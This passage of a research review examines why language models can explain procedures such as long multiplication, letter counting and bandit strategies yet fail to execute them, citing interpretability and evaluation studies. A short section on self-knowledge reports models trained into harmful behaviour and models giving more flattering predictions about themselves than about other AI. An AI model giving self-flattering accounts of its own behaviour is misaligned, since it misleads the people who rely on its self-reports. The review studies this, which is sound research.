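| | Llama3.1-8B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses its partial products and adds them correctly | 12.2 | 54.4 | 58.4 |
| Uses its partial products and adds them wrongly | 26.2 | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| Writes a sum that adds up but gets it another way | 7.9 | 15.8 | 23.6 |
| Neither uses its partial products nor adds up | 53.7 | 23.8 | 10.2 |

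In nearly a quarter of its answers, Qwen3-8B showed correct-looking working that it did not rely on. The share was 40.3% for the larger Qwen3-14B, although it got slightly more answers right. The larger model may be like an adult who knows that 25 × 16 is 400 and writes out the working only because the teacher wants to see it. Hong and colleagues draw no general conclusion about model size from this one comparison.

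They call the other way of getting the answer "direct recall", but their test cannot distinguish recall from calculation by a hidden route, such as the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also cannot show whether a model ignored a changed partial product or noticed the error and silently corrected it. A model that used the changed number but added it wrongly would count as not using it, which probably makes weak adders such as Llama3.1-8B look less dependent on their working than they are.

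Hong and colleagues then trained the models to make the written steps match the internal ones. In one method, they had each model write many solutions, kept those in which the classifier's output matched the written steps, and trained the model on them without checking whether the answers were right. Gemma2-9B's accuracy still rose from 62.9% to 81.4%, and Llama3.1-8B's from 34.7% to 46.0%. For Qwen3-8B, a different method that also rewarded correct answers worked best, raising accuracy from 76.3% to 84.7%.

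The training changed how the models calculated, not just how they described it. Among problems where the match between written and internal steps had improved, changing the partial products altered the output 29% of the time before training and 72% afterwards. The models could already write the right steps before training, and they multiplied better once they relied on those steps. Part of the gain may have come from selecting solutions that used their partial products and added them correctly, since these were probably right more often than the rest.

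Training a model on a method does not always help. Balter and colleagues gave two Qwen models small sets of extra weights, each trained on about 1,000 worked examples of a single method: multiplying in columns, splitting a factor into parts, or rounding and then adjusting. In 432 comparisons per model, the larger model improved on 4 problems and got worse on 117, and the smaller improved on 1 and got worse on 113. Extra weights trained only on the general format of written reasoning also made results worse, so the methods themselves may not be the cause. One difference between the studies is that a computer program wrote the worked examples here, while Hong and colleagues trained each model on its own solutions.

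### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Each of these studies leaves out something needed to settle whether the skill is missing, different or overloaded. The Anthropic researchers asked for an explanation but studied a sum the model got right. Bolton and colleagues allowed no written steps, Hong and colleagues always required them, and Balter and colleagues compared models that wrote very different amounts. Zhang came closest by testing the same models on numbers of the same lengths, with and without written steps. But he supplied the steps himself, and his prompt for direct answers forbade the method he was testing.

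A better experiment would use one model, one set of numbers and one method, and vary only how much working the model can write out. The model would first explain long multiplication in its own words, without tools. It would then multiply the same numbers under three conditions: answering immediately, with room for only the partial products, and with room for every carry and intermediate total. If accuracy rose to nearly 100% with enough room, that would show the model had the skill but lacked the space to use it, whereas accuracy that stayed low even when every step was as small as 5 + 4 would show it lacked the skill.

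Room to write before answering could also help for reasons unrelated to the method, since each additional token gives the network another forward pass. The experiment should therefore include a condition in which the model writes the same amount of irrelevant text before it answers. To test whether the model uses the method it described, the researchers would change a partial product, as Hong and colleagues did, and check whether the answer changes to match. They would need to do this on problems the model gets wrong as well as those it gets right, because a model may use the school method on easy numbers but rely on a rough estimate and a last digit for long ones.

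## Why models miscount letters they can spell

Counting the r's in "strawberry" takes ten steps, one for each letter, and each step only requires checking whether the letter is an r. A model that slipped once in every 100 steps would still get the count right about 90% of the time, so the buildup of errors over long executions explains little here. Yet *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) reports that even the largest models used to answer that the word has two r's. The models may have been unable to count, lacked access to the individual letters, or represented the right count internally but failed to report it.

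### Tokens instead of letters

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that the model never receives a word as a sequence of letters. A tokenizer first cuts the text into strings that occur often in writing. GPT-4o's tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into st, raw and berry, according to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024). The network receives one embedding for each piece. To count the r's, it must have learned from other text that st contains none, raw contains one and berry contains two.

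Itzhak and Levy, cited in *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025), found that models trained on word pieces could recover the correct spellings. But a model has to learn the same spelling many times, because capitals and punctuation change the tokens that make up a word. Rabe and colleagues list 16 ways of writing "strawberry", with different capitals and punctuation, for which GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 different tokens. The plain word becomes str, aw and berry. With an opening quotation mark, it becomes 's (also the possessive ending), tr, aw and berry.

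Once a model has spelled out a word, as in s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y, the letters are separate items in its text, and it can go through them one by one. It has to recall the spelling only once and no longer has to count letters inside tokens. A person counting on paper does much the same. Uzan and Pinter mention telling a model to spell the word and letting it run code as ways to reduce the errors.

Most of the studies below required an immediate answer, so the models couldn't write out the letters and count them one by one. These studies measure execution under that restriction, but they didn't test whether the models could explain how to count letters.

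### How much the missing letters explain

If tokenization causes the errors, changing how letters reach the model should change its accuracy. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) describes doing this by putting separators between the letters of a string so that the tokenizer can't merge them. Uzan and Pinter list the paper among the studies that found tokenization crucial, but object that separators make the input longer and unlike the text the models learned from.

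Researchers studied natural differences between words by asking seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, questions about words of four to ten letters. The models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 89% of the time. Accuracy was almost unrelated to the number of tokens in the word (an average correlation of −0.05). It correlated more strongly with word length (−0.21) and the letter's true count (−0.31), so the models tended to do worse on longer words and on letters that occurred more often.

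Tokens mattered more when the models had to find a letter's position. The models located the last occurrence of a letter only 32% of the time, and most of them did worse when the letter was in a long token. That makes sense if a model knows roughly which letters a token contains but not where they are.

The weak correlation for counting doesn't rule out tokenization as a cause, however. Splitting a word into three tokens hides its letters just as splitting it into two does, so comparing the two gives little evidence of how the model would count if it received each letter separately. The correlation with the true count could also arise because most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model biased towards answering 1 would do well on ordinary words and badly on words like "strawberry".

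Rabe and colleagues changed the input itself. They trained pairs of small models from scratch on the same text, and in one of each pair they mixed the spelling of every token t into its embedding:

e(t) = ½ × (e_token(t) + e_letters(t))

The first term is an ordinary embedding. The second is the sum of embeddings for the token's first 16 bytes (its letters, in English), each marked with its position. On 2,450 counting questions, the largest model (about 0.9 billion parameters) scored 12.6% without the second term and 27.4% with it. Asked how many r's are in "strawberry", the model without the second term answered 2 and the model with it answered 3.

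Supplying the letters more than doubled the score, so their absence was part of the problem. But the model still got nearly three-quarters of the questions wrong. A model that small probably hadn't learned to count well either, and the result doesn't show how much a large model would gain from seeing the letters.

### A count that researchers can read inside the model

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that models often work out the right count and then fail to report it. They tested Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each model had to complete prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" in a single forward pass. The answers to the 10,000 prompts were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would score 33%.

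The models scored close to that, and versions trained to follow instructions reached only about 40%. Larger models did no better. The models' answers hardly depended on the word. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three numbers.

Datta and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to read the count of a letter from the network's internal state at each layer, and tested them on words that were not in their training data. At the last token of the word, the classifiers were right more than 80% of the time in most layers of every model. In Qwen2.5-3B, their accuracy on single tokens was over 90% in the early layers. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, accuracy stayed below 80% in every layer, so some of the information seems to get lost between the word and the answer. The classifiers could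 read the right count even when the model's answer was wrong.

This is good evidence that the models know how their tokens are spelled, but weaker evidence that they had counted anything. Each classifier dealt with only one letter, so unlike the model, it never had to work out which letter the question was about. Counting is also close to a weighted sum, which is what such a classifier computes. If the model's internal state records that "raw" has one r and "berry" has two, the classifier could do the adding itself.

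To find where the answer goes wrong, the researchers converted the state at each layer into probabilities, as if the network had stopped there. They tracked the gap

gap = P(the answer the model gave) − P(the right answer)

on about 100 questions that the model got wrong. The gap widened in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the feed-forward part of the second-to-last layer added about 4 percentage points, and the attention and feed-forward parts of the last layer added about 9 and 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the effect (7.5 points) came from the last feed-forward part. Datta and colleagues call these parts "negative circuits", because they favour a habitual answer over the right one.

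A network's last layers turn its internal state into a choice of token. A model that tends to answer 1 would probably assign 1 an increasingly high probability through these layers, whether or not it had a better answer available. A widening gap therefore does not have to mean that the network is suppressing a count.

The study's one causal test was *activation patching*. The researchers ran a model on a prompt such as "The number of a's in apple is" and stored its internal activity. They then ran it on an altered prompt, such as one about "ada", put a piece of the stored activity in its place, and measured how far the model moved back towards the first prompt's answer:

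restoration = (patched − altered) / (original − altered)

Here each term is the model's preference for the original answer over the other likely ones. A component with negative restoration pushes the model away from the right answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, one attention head in the last layer had a restoration of about −10% to −15%. No single head carried the letter information to the end of the prompt.

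The test used only pairs in which the model already leaned towards the right answer on the original prompt. It therefore shows that a component can work against right answers, but not that the component causes wrong ones. Datta and colleagues did not switch off the suppressing components to see whether wrong answers became right, and they leave repairs to later work.

### Attempts to release the count

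If the right count is present in the model but suppressed, the model knows the letters and can count them. Developers should then change how the last layers choose the answer rather than give the model more practice at counting. Such knowledge would be odd by human standards, because a suppressed count affects neither what the model does nor what it can tell anyone. Typists who can't say where the letters are on a keyboard still use what they know when they type.

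The idea predicts that removing the interference will bring out the right answer. Researchers have tested this on related tasks, with mixed results.

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked models how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8, although a classifier could read the true number from its internal state. He traced the 8 to a single late feed-forward block. Removing the block never produced the right count; the model still answered 8 for lists of nine to eleven words and answered 16 for longer ones. In the 3-billion-parameter version, replacing the equivalent block's output with an average gave the right answer for three of the six list lengths he tried.

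Venkatesh describes the block as overwriting a correct count, but his measurements make this doubtful for the smaller model. Just before the block, the leading answer was 12 for every list from eight to fifteen words, so the block replaced one wrong answer with another. The classifier may have succeeded by detecting the prompt's length, since each extra "apple" adds one token.

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, had seven models count the items in short lists. When a model answered wrongly, a classifier could still read the true count in 85–96% of cases. Some errors followed a regular pattern. On one set of lists, Qwen2.5-32B always counted ten items correctly but counted eleven correctly only 5% of the time, and it tended to replace odd numbers with even ones. Gemma 2 27B made the same kind of error. Reversing and halving the output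 of a late feed-forward block corrected 20–25% of the failures in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma. In Qwen2.5-32B, the change corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 right answers wrong.

Tests on lists also give little support to the idea that more tokens make counting harder. All seven models counted random strings more accurately than common words, although the strings took about four times as many tokens per item. Ait Hou and colleagues warn that random strings are also easier to tell apart. And unlike the letters in a word, the items in a list are visible to the model however the tokenizer splits them.

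Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, reports the most successful repair. In Qwen3-8B, he found that the direction that encodes a count in the model's internal state is almost at right angles to the directions that make the model write a digit. The cosine of the angle was at most 0.032, about what two random directions would give. On this account, the count doesn't affect the output because the directions are misaligned, not because something suppresses it.

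Retraining only the part of the output that produces the digits 1 to 9 helped when the model had to choose among those digits, but accuracy was 0% when it could write anything. Retraining a small set of weights in the attention layers worked much better, raising accuracy with unrestricted output from about 7% to 96% on questions such as how many cats a passage mentions. The improvement was less complete for letters. By Garcia's layer-by-layer measure, the right digit rose from about 32,000th to 16th place among the tokens the model might write.

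Garcia's result is the best evidence that a model can represent a count it doesn't output, because a small change to how information moves through the network had a large effect. But he trained 7.67 million weights on counting, which may have taught the model part of the skill instead of letting it use one it already had. Accuracy before training also ranged from 0.1% to 38.8% depending on the prompt's form and the answer length he allowed, so some of the original failure came from how he tested the model.

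Models that miscount letters have spelling information that they fail to use. It is still unclear whether they finish the count before they answer.

### A correct trace and a wrong final count

A model can also give the wrong count after it has spelled the word out. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, call this a *procedural hallucination*, which they define as a wrong answer when the prompt and an explicit procedure determine the right one. In their example, a model lists the letters of "strawberry" and keeps a running count of the r's. Its final answer was right when the written trace was short but wrong once the trace grew past a length of 10. The model answered 6 at length 20 and 8 at length 30, although every letter and running count in the trace was correct.

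The researchers think the model picked up the wrong total. The 6 matched the number of r's in the whole trace, and the 8 matched a count over its most recent part. Their "binding intervention" forced the final answer to match the count for the word itself, and the answer was then 3 at every length they tested. This comes close to supplying the answer, so it confirms that the right number was available in the trace, but not that the model could have found it unaided. The strawberry test is also limited to one paragraph of an appendix that doesn't name the model or give the number of runs, so it is better treated as an illustration than as a finding.

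Their main experiments are more solid, but they test recall instead of counting. A prompt pairs KEY1 with "apple", adds filler text, pairs KEY2 with "banana", adds more filler, and asks for KEY1. In one test with 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B often named the wrong word. In 74% of those errors, a classifier could still identify the right word from the model's final internal state, compared with about 2% by guessing. With 1,024 tokens of filler, the model got none of 400 questions right. When the researchers repeated the correct pairing every 128 tokens, it got 399 right.

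These results make the strawberry example believable. A model that can match a word to the wrong key could also match a total to the wrong word. This failure differs from the one Datta and colleagues describe because the right number is already in the text, available to every later forward pass. Tokenization is also a less likely explanation, since the letters have been written out by then.

### Altered spellings and newer models

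Newer models usually answer correctly when asked how many r's are in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* says the failure lasted "until recently", and Rabe and colleagues agree that the most advanced models get the question right when asked directly. But in November 2025 they found that small changes could still cause errors. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 failed on variants of the question, and Gemini failed when they added an extra r to "strawberry" and a parenthesis. They say such examples were not hard to find.

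They also present screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers trained the answer into recent models. That would explain why a model can succeed on the original question and fail on a near copy. But people have written so much about the r's in "strawberry" that a model could also have learned the answer from ordinary web text. A misspelling also changes the tokens, so a model that had learned how "strawberry" is spelled, rather than just memorizing the answer, might still fail. Either way, a right answer to the original question is now poor evidence that a model can count letters.

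The failures are selected examples, so they can't show how often the strongest models of 2026 miscount. Uzan and Pinter's benchmark is large enough to measure an error rate, but the best model it tested was GPT-4o, and they left out models whose tokenizers they couldn't inspect. Results from small models tested without written steps, like those of Datta and colleagues, are even less certain to apply to current systems, which can spell a word out before they answer.

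### Counting letters in a word one hears

Rabe and colleagues report that Shin and Kaneko compared models with people on spelling tasks in 2024 and found that the models struggled. A person reading "strawberry" can see all ten letters and only has to count them, but a model that receives the word as the tokens "st", "raw" and "berry" has to retrieve the letters first.

Someone who hears the word is in a position closer to the model's, because they have to recall the spelling and count letters they can't see. The double r in "berry" is a single sound, so a person who counted by ear would answer two, the same wrong answer that models gave. The match may be a coincidence, since a text model doesn't process sound. Most literate adults could correct themselves by spelling the word silently or writing it down.

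Datta and colleagues, Karim and colleagues, and Uzan and Pinter tested only models, so their results can't show how people would do on the same task. In a fair experiment, researchers would read words aloud and ask some listeners for an immediate count of a letter, while giving others time and paper. Models would get the same words, with and without room to spell them out. Some words should contain the letter three times, because a person in a hurry might also default to answering one or two.

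## How often explanation leads execution, and how often the reverse

Most studies of arithmetic and letter counting began with a known failure of execution, so they cannot show how often, in general, models explain procedures better than they execute them. Research on *agents*, models that act step by step by making moves in a game or calling other programs, is similarly skewed toward failures of execution. Researchers in that field speak of a *knowing-doing gap*, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* describes as a model producing the right algorithm for a task and then failing to carry it out. They have no equally common name for a model that acts correctly but explains the task incorrectly. But studies that record both kinds of mismatch find both.

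### A measure with a direction

*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could tell when a task requires an outside tool. Of the 1,076 tasks, 310 needed tools throughout, such as requests for live data, and 398 needed none, such as translations and summaries. The other 368 were mixed, such as asking for the capital of France and today's weather there.

Each model faced every task twice. In the knowing test, it saw the task and a list of tools and marked each tool as necessary or unnecessary, without doing the task. In the acting test, it received the task with the tools ready to use, and the researchers recorded which ones it called. To judge by the published figures, a response counted as right only if it included exactly the required tools. Li and colleagues then calculated

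directional gap = P(knowing right, acting wrong) − P(knowing wrong, acting right)

A positive gap means that the model scores higher on knowing than on acting. In the four-cell table, the gap is *b* − *c*, the difference between the overall success rates for knowing (*a* + *b*) and acting (*a* + *c*). A gap near zero means only that the model did about equally well on both tests.

The table shows results for two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. The figures are percentages of tasks, except the gap, which is in percentage points.

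| | Both right | Only knowing right | Only acting right | Both wrong | Directional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools needed, direct | 53.23 | 43.87 | 1.29 | 1.61 | +42.58 |
| Tools needed, reasoning | 92.16 | 4.31 | 2.35 | 1.18 | +1.96 |
| Mixed, direct | 0.27 | 3.80 | 8.15 | 87.77 | −4.35 |
| Mixed, reasoning | 2.22 | 4.17 | 13.33 | 80.28 | −9.16 |
| No tools needed, direct | 6.28 | 1.76 | 38.94 | 53.02 | −37.18 |
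| No tools needed, reasoning | 4.77 | 19.85 | 13.57 | 61.81 | +6.28 |

When tasks needed tools, the gap was +42.58 for the direct version and +1.96 for the reasoning version. Both versions judged about 97% of these tasks correctly, but the direct version acted correctly on only 55% of them and the reasoning version on 95%. When tasks needed no tools, the direct version's gap was −37.18. Its average over all the tasks was only −2.97 because the positive and negative gaps largely cancelled out.

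A model's gap can be small even when its knowing and acting often disagree. On tasks that needed no tools, Gemini 3 Pro had a gap of −4.27, but its knowing and acting disagreed on 49% of them. Only the judgement was right on 22% of the tasks, and only the action on 27%.

All 18 models had a positive gap on tasks that needed tools. On mixed tasks, 11 had a positive gap, six had a negative one, and GPT-4o's was zero because its two kinds of mismatch were equally frequent, at 4.89% each. On tasks that needed no tools, 11 gaps were positive and seven negative. Reasoning did not always narrow the gap, which widens if a model judges better without acting better. GPT-5 had the widest gap, +72.55 on mixed tasks, because it judged 82% of them correctly but acted correctly on 9%.

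A tendency to mark every tool as necessary could explain much of this pattern. The main test seems to have offered no irrelevant tools, since Li and colleagues added those in a later experiment. A model that marked every tool as necessary would then score 100% when all the tools were needed and 0% when none were. The direct version of Qwen3-235B came close, with 97% and 8%. Its large positive gap on tasks that needed all the tools may be due as much to this tendency as to any ability to identify when it needs help.

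The two tests also gave the models different goals. The instructions in the knowing test were to mark a tool as unnecessary if the model could manage without it, but the prompt in the acting test contained only the task, with no instruction to avoid extra calls. Making an unnecessary call also doesn't mean that a model has failed the task. Qwen3-Max called tools on most of the tasks that needed none, and still solved 96% of them. The study is good evidence that models can judge correctly and act wrongly, or the reverse, but it is a poor guide to how often they fail at procedures they can explain.

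### Choosing buttons and locating cafés

Researchers have come closer to the explain-execute gap with a problem called a *multi-armed bandit*. A player repeatedly chooses among several buttons, each of which pays a random reward with an unknown average, and tries to earn as much as possible. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, told Google's Gemma 2 27B to write down a standard algorithm for this problem, calculate the value it assigns to each button, and choose accordingly. In one run, the model gave the rule as

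value = average reward + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the number of presses so far and *n* the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term favours buttons the player knows little about, and a button that the player has never pressed has an infinite value.

After pressing blue four times and green seven times, the model assigned a value of 1.17 to blue, 1.47 to green and infinity to every untried button. The values for blue and green were too low, but the right choice was still any untried button. The model had correctly written that the algorithm picks the highest value, yet it chose green and said it would explore the others later.

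Over 64 games of 50 presses each, Gemma 2 27B identified the highest-value button about 87% of the time. In those cases, it chose that button only about a quarter of the time or slightly less. The paper's percentages vary slightly between passages. Its most common mistake was to choose the best of the buttons it had already tried.

Every mistake of that kind must have happened while at least one button was untried, because otherwise the best tried button would have been the right choice. The model therefore seems to have explored too little. In a related experiment, the researchers had the model start by trying every button, and it then did almost as well as the standard algorithm. The first experiment showed a clear gap between explanation and execution, since the model wrote out a rule and broke it a few lines later. But the cause was probably a strong bias towards buttons that had already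 produced rewards, much like the bias of the children who kept using the old sorting rule.

Smaller models often failed earlier, in the reasoning itself. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports a similar test with three buttons, in which Qwen2.5-7B reasoned correctly at only 13.7% of steps and chose correctly in 41.6% of those. A version trained further as a research assistant reasoned correctly at 16.5% of steps and chose correctly in 50.3% of those. With the further training, the share of correctly reasoned steps that ended in a wrong choice fell from 58% to 50%. Such failures stayed at about 8% of all steps, because the further-trained model reasoned correctly more often and so had more chances to fail this way.

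*Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) used an economic model that Harold Hotelling published in 1929. In it, two sellers choose where to locate and what to charge, and each customer goes to the seller with the lower total of price and travel cost. In one version of Singh's questions, two cafés in a seaside resort compete for 1,000 tourists a day. Singh measured the gap between explanation and execution on three questions that required working backwards from data, for example from a rival's prices to its costs. GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer identified the right principle and whether it applied the principle correctly.

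GPT-4.1-mini identified the right principle in 37 of its 135 answers (19% to 33%, depending on the prompt) but applied it correctly in only one of the 135. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, identified the principle about as often, 36 times, but applied it correctly 20 times.

One prompt told the models to state the principles, then make predictions, then decide. Singh concludes that this prompt "fully closes" the gap for GPT-5-mini, because the model then got the principle right and the execution right equally often, at 25.9% each. But he also reports a gap of 14.8% for the same condition, which seems to be the share of answers with the right principle and the wrong execution. If so, his percentages correspond to the following counts out of 27.

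| GPT-5-mini | Ordinary prompt | Three-phase prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right principle | 10 | 7 |
| Right execution | 5 | 7 |
| Right principle, wrong execution | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong principle, right execution | 3 | 4 |

The three-phase prompt may have helped, but the equal totals still include four failures in each direction, which cancel out. The totals also became equal partly because the model identified the right principle less often. With samples this small, two or three answers account for most of the change.

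The standard for correct execution must also have been strict. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 5.8 points out of 10 on these three questions, so many of its answers must have been partly right, yet none counted as correctly executed.

More recent models show a smaller gap on medical decisions, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that on 3.1% to 9.1% of cancer cases, a model mentioned the correct next step in its reasoning but did not choose it. The most cautious models did this most, often because they asked for more information. Gemini 3.1 Pro did it least, but partly because it was more willing to choose a treatment, often the wrong one, so a small gap does not guarantee good decisions.

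### Skills without a correct description

Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a small example of the opposite pattern when it added by one method and described another. To look for larger examples, researchers have trained models on data that follows a rule without stating it, then asked the models about their own behaviour. Models that followed the rule but could not report it would resemble the typists.

Models can often report what they have learned, at least in outline. According to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), Betley, Bao and colleagues found in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) that models can accurately describe their learned behaviours. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports a similar result for models that had become harmful through training. These models rated themselves as more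 harmful without seeing any examples of their behaviour, and their ratings shifted back after further training corrected it. The effect was strong in models trained on trivia but weaker and less consistent in models trained on code. Rating oneself as harmful is also much easier than stating a rule in full.

Models' self-reports may be less specific to the model than they appear. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) had models predict how they would behave in nine kinds of situation, such as when a user pushes back on an answer. These predictions were no more accurate than the models' answers to the same questions about capable AI agents in general. Other models' predictions about themselves also matched a model's behaviour at least as well as its own predictions did. The answers were more flattering when the questions were about the model itself.

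Training can make models better at predicting their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), models trained to do this outperformed other models trained on the same data, which suggests they had some access to information about themselves. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found that training helped, but its tests on other models gave no direct evidence of special access to such information. In one of its examples, two models said that an edit to a prompt would not change their answer, but the edit changed it from 623 to 622.

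These studies show that models act in ways they describe only roughly or wrongly. However, most of the studies concern tendencies, such as giving in to pressure, which have no correct result, so they fit the expert's cell *c* less well than the addition case does.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes the much broader claim that rules cannot capture the most valuable things models can do. If readable rules did describe everything a model does, they would amount to an *expert system*, a type of program popular in the 1980s that ran on rules collected from human experts. But expert systems proved much weaker than language models. Cheng concludes that no such rules can exist, and that whatever models can do beyond expert systems is what rules cannot capture.

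The history shows only that the rules people managed to write were too weak, which leaves open whether other readable rules could be strong enough. The conclusion also goes further than the argument, because it could be possible to describe many of a model's valuable abilities even if the model as a whole can't be described. Long multiplication, for example, has a complete set of written rules, and a model that follows them reliably is still useful.

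Cheng's second argument tries to fix the first of these problems. His example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*, whose best cut depends on interacting factors such as the angle of his wrist, the force he applies and the gap between the bones. Cheng argues that rules about separate cases cannot in principle capture quantities that vary continuously and depend on one another. But Polanyi's rule for cyclists relates such quantities, since it gives the curve to steer for any speed and angle of lean. The rule doesn't help anyone learn to ride, so it supports the more modest view that some skills are impractical to teach in words.

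Even so, Cheng is right that models do many things for which nobody has written a full procedure, such as continuing a story in its author's style. Researchers can't easily include these skills in tests of the explain-execute gap, because there is no correct explanation to grade against. Instead they test tasks like long multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi, which are explained in textbooks and which models have read about many times. This choice makes cell *b* look common and cell *c* look rare, so we can't tell from these studies which pattern is more typical of models.

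### One explanation against many executions

Grading can tilt the comparison in the same direction. A researcher who asks a model to explain long multiplication usually grades one general answer, which doesn't get harder as the numbers get longer. The same researcher may then grade execution on numbers of two, three, four and more digits. If the explanation is right and p₁ to p_m are the success rates at *m* levels of difficulty, with equally many problems at each, then

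gap = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_m) / m

Adding harder problems that the model can't solve pushes the gap between explanation and execution towards 100%. In Balter and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 got about 99% of three-digit multiplications right, 68% of four-digit ones and under 1% of five-digit ones. If it also explained the method correctly, the same model would have a gap of about 1% on three-digit numbers alone, 17% if the test included four-digit numbers, and 44% if it also included five-digit ones.

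Tests of human experts often examine explanation in more detail than execution. Logan's typists typed ordinary text but had to locate every letter, and the sugar factory questionnaire covered far more situations than good players met. Part of the contrast between experts and models may therefore arise because tests of models examine execution in more detail.

This bias cannot account for all the evidence. Schmied and colleagues compared each calculation with the choice that followed it, so both were equally easy to test. In Zhang's ten-digit tests, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the gap even though they had to break down each problem rather than explain the method once.

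In a matched design, the model would explain and execute the procedure separately for every input. For 4738 × 2916, it would have to say which pairs of digits contribute to each column, such as 8 × 9, 3 × 1 and 7 × 6 for the hundreds, without working out the products. Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves 16 such pairs, and two five-digit numbers 25, so the explanation would grow along with the calculation. A program could check both, with the same rule for partly correct answers. Explaining might still be easier than multiplying, but not because the model had to explain only once.

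The model should explain and execute in separate conversations, since an explanation already in the text can guide the calculation. Both tasks should allow the same length of response and number of attempts. At each level of difficulty, the researcher should report all four combinations of correct or incorrect explanation and correct or incorrect execution. Two studies already do part of this. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) pairs each decision by a model with questions about the same situation that the model answers separately. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) grades both people and models on their answer and stated rule for each visual puzzle.

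For a fair count in cell *c*, the tests would also need procedures that no textbook explains. A researcher could invent a rule for rearranging strings of letters, teach it to models and people through examples alone, and then ask them to apply it to new strings and state it. If cases where models stated the rule correctly but misapplied it still outnumbered the reverse, exposure to textbook explanations could not be the reason.
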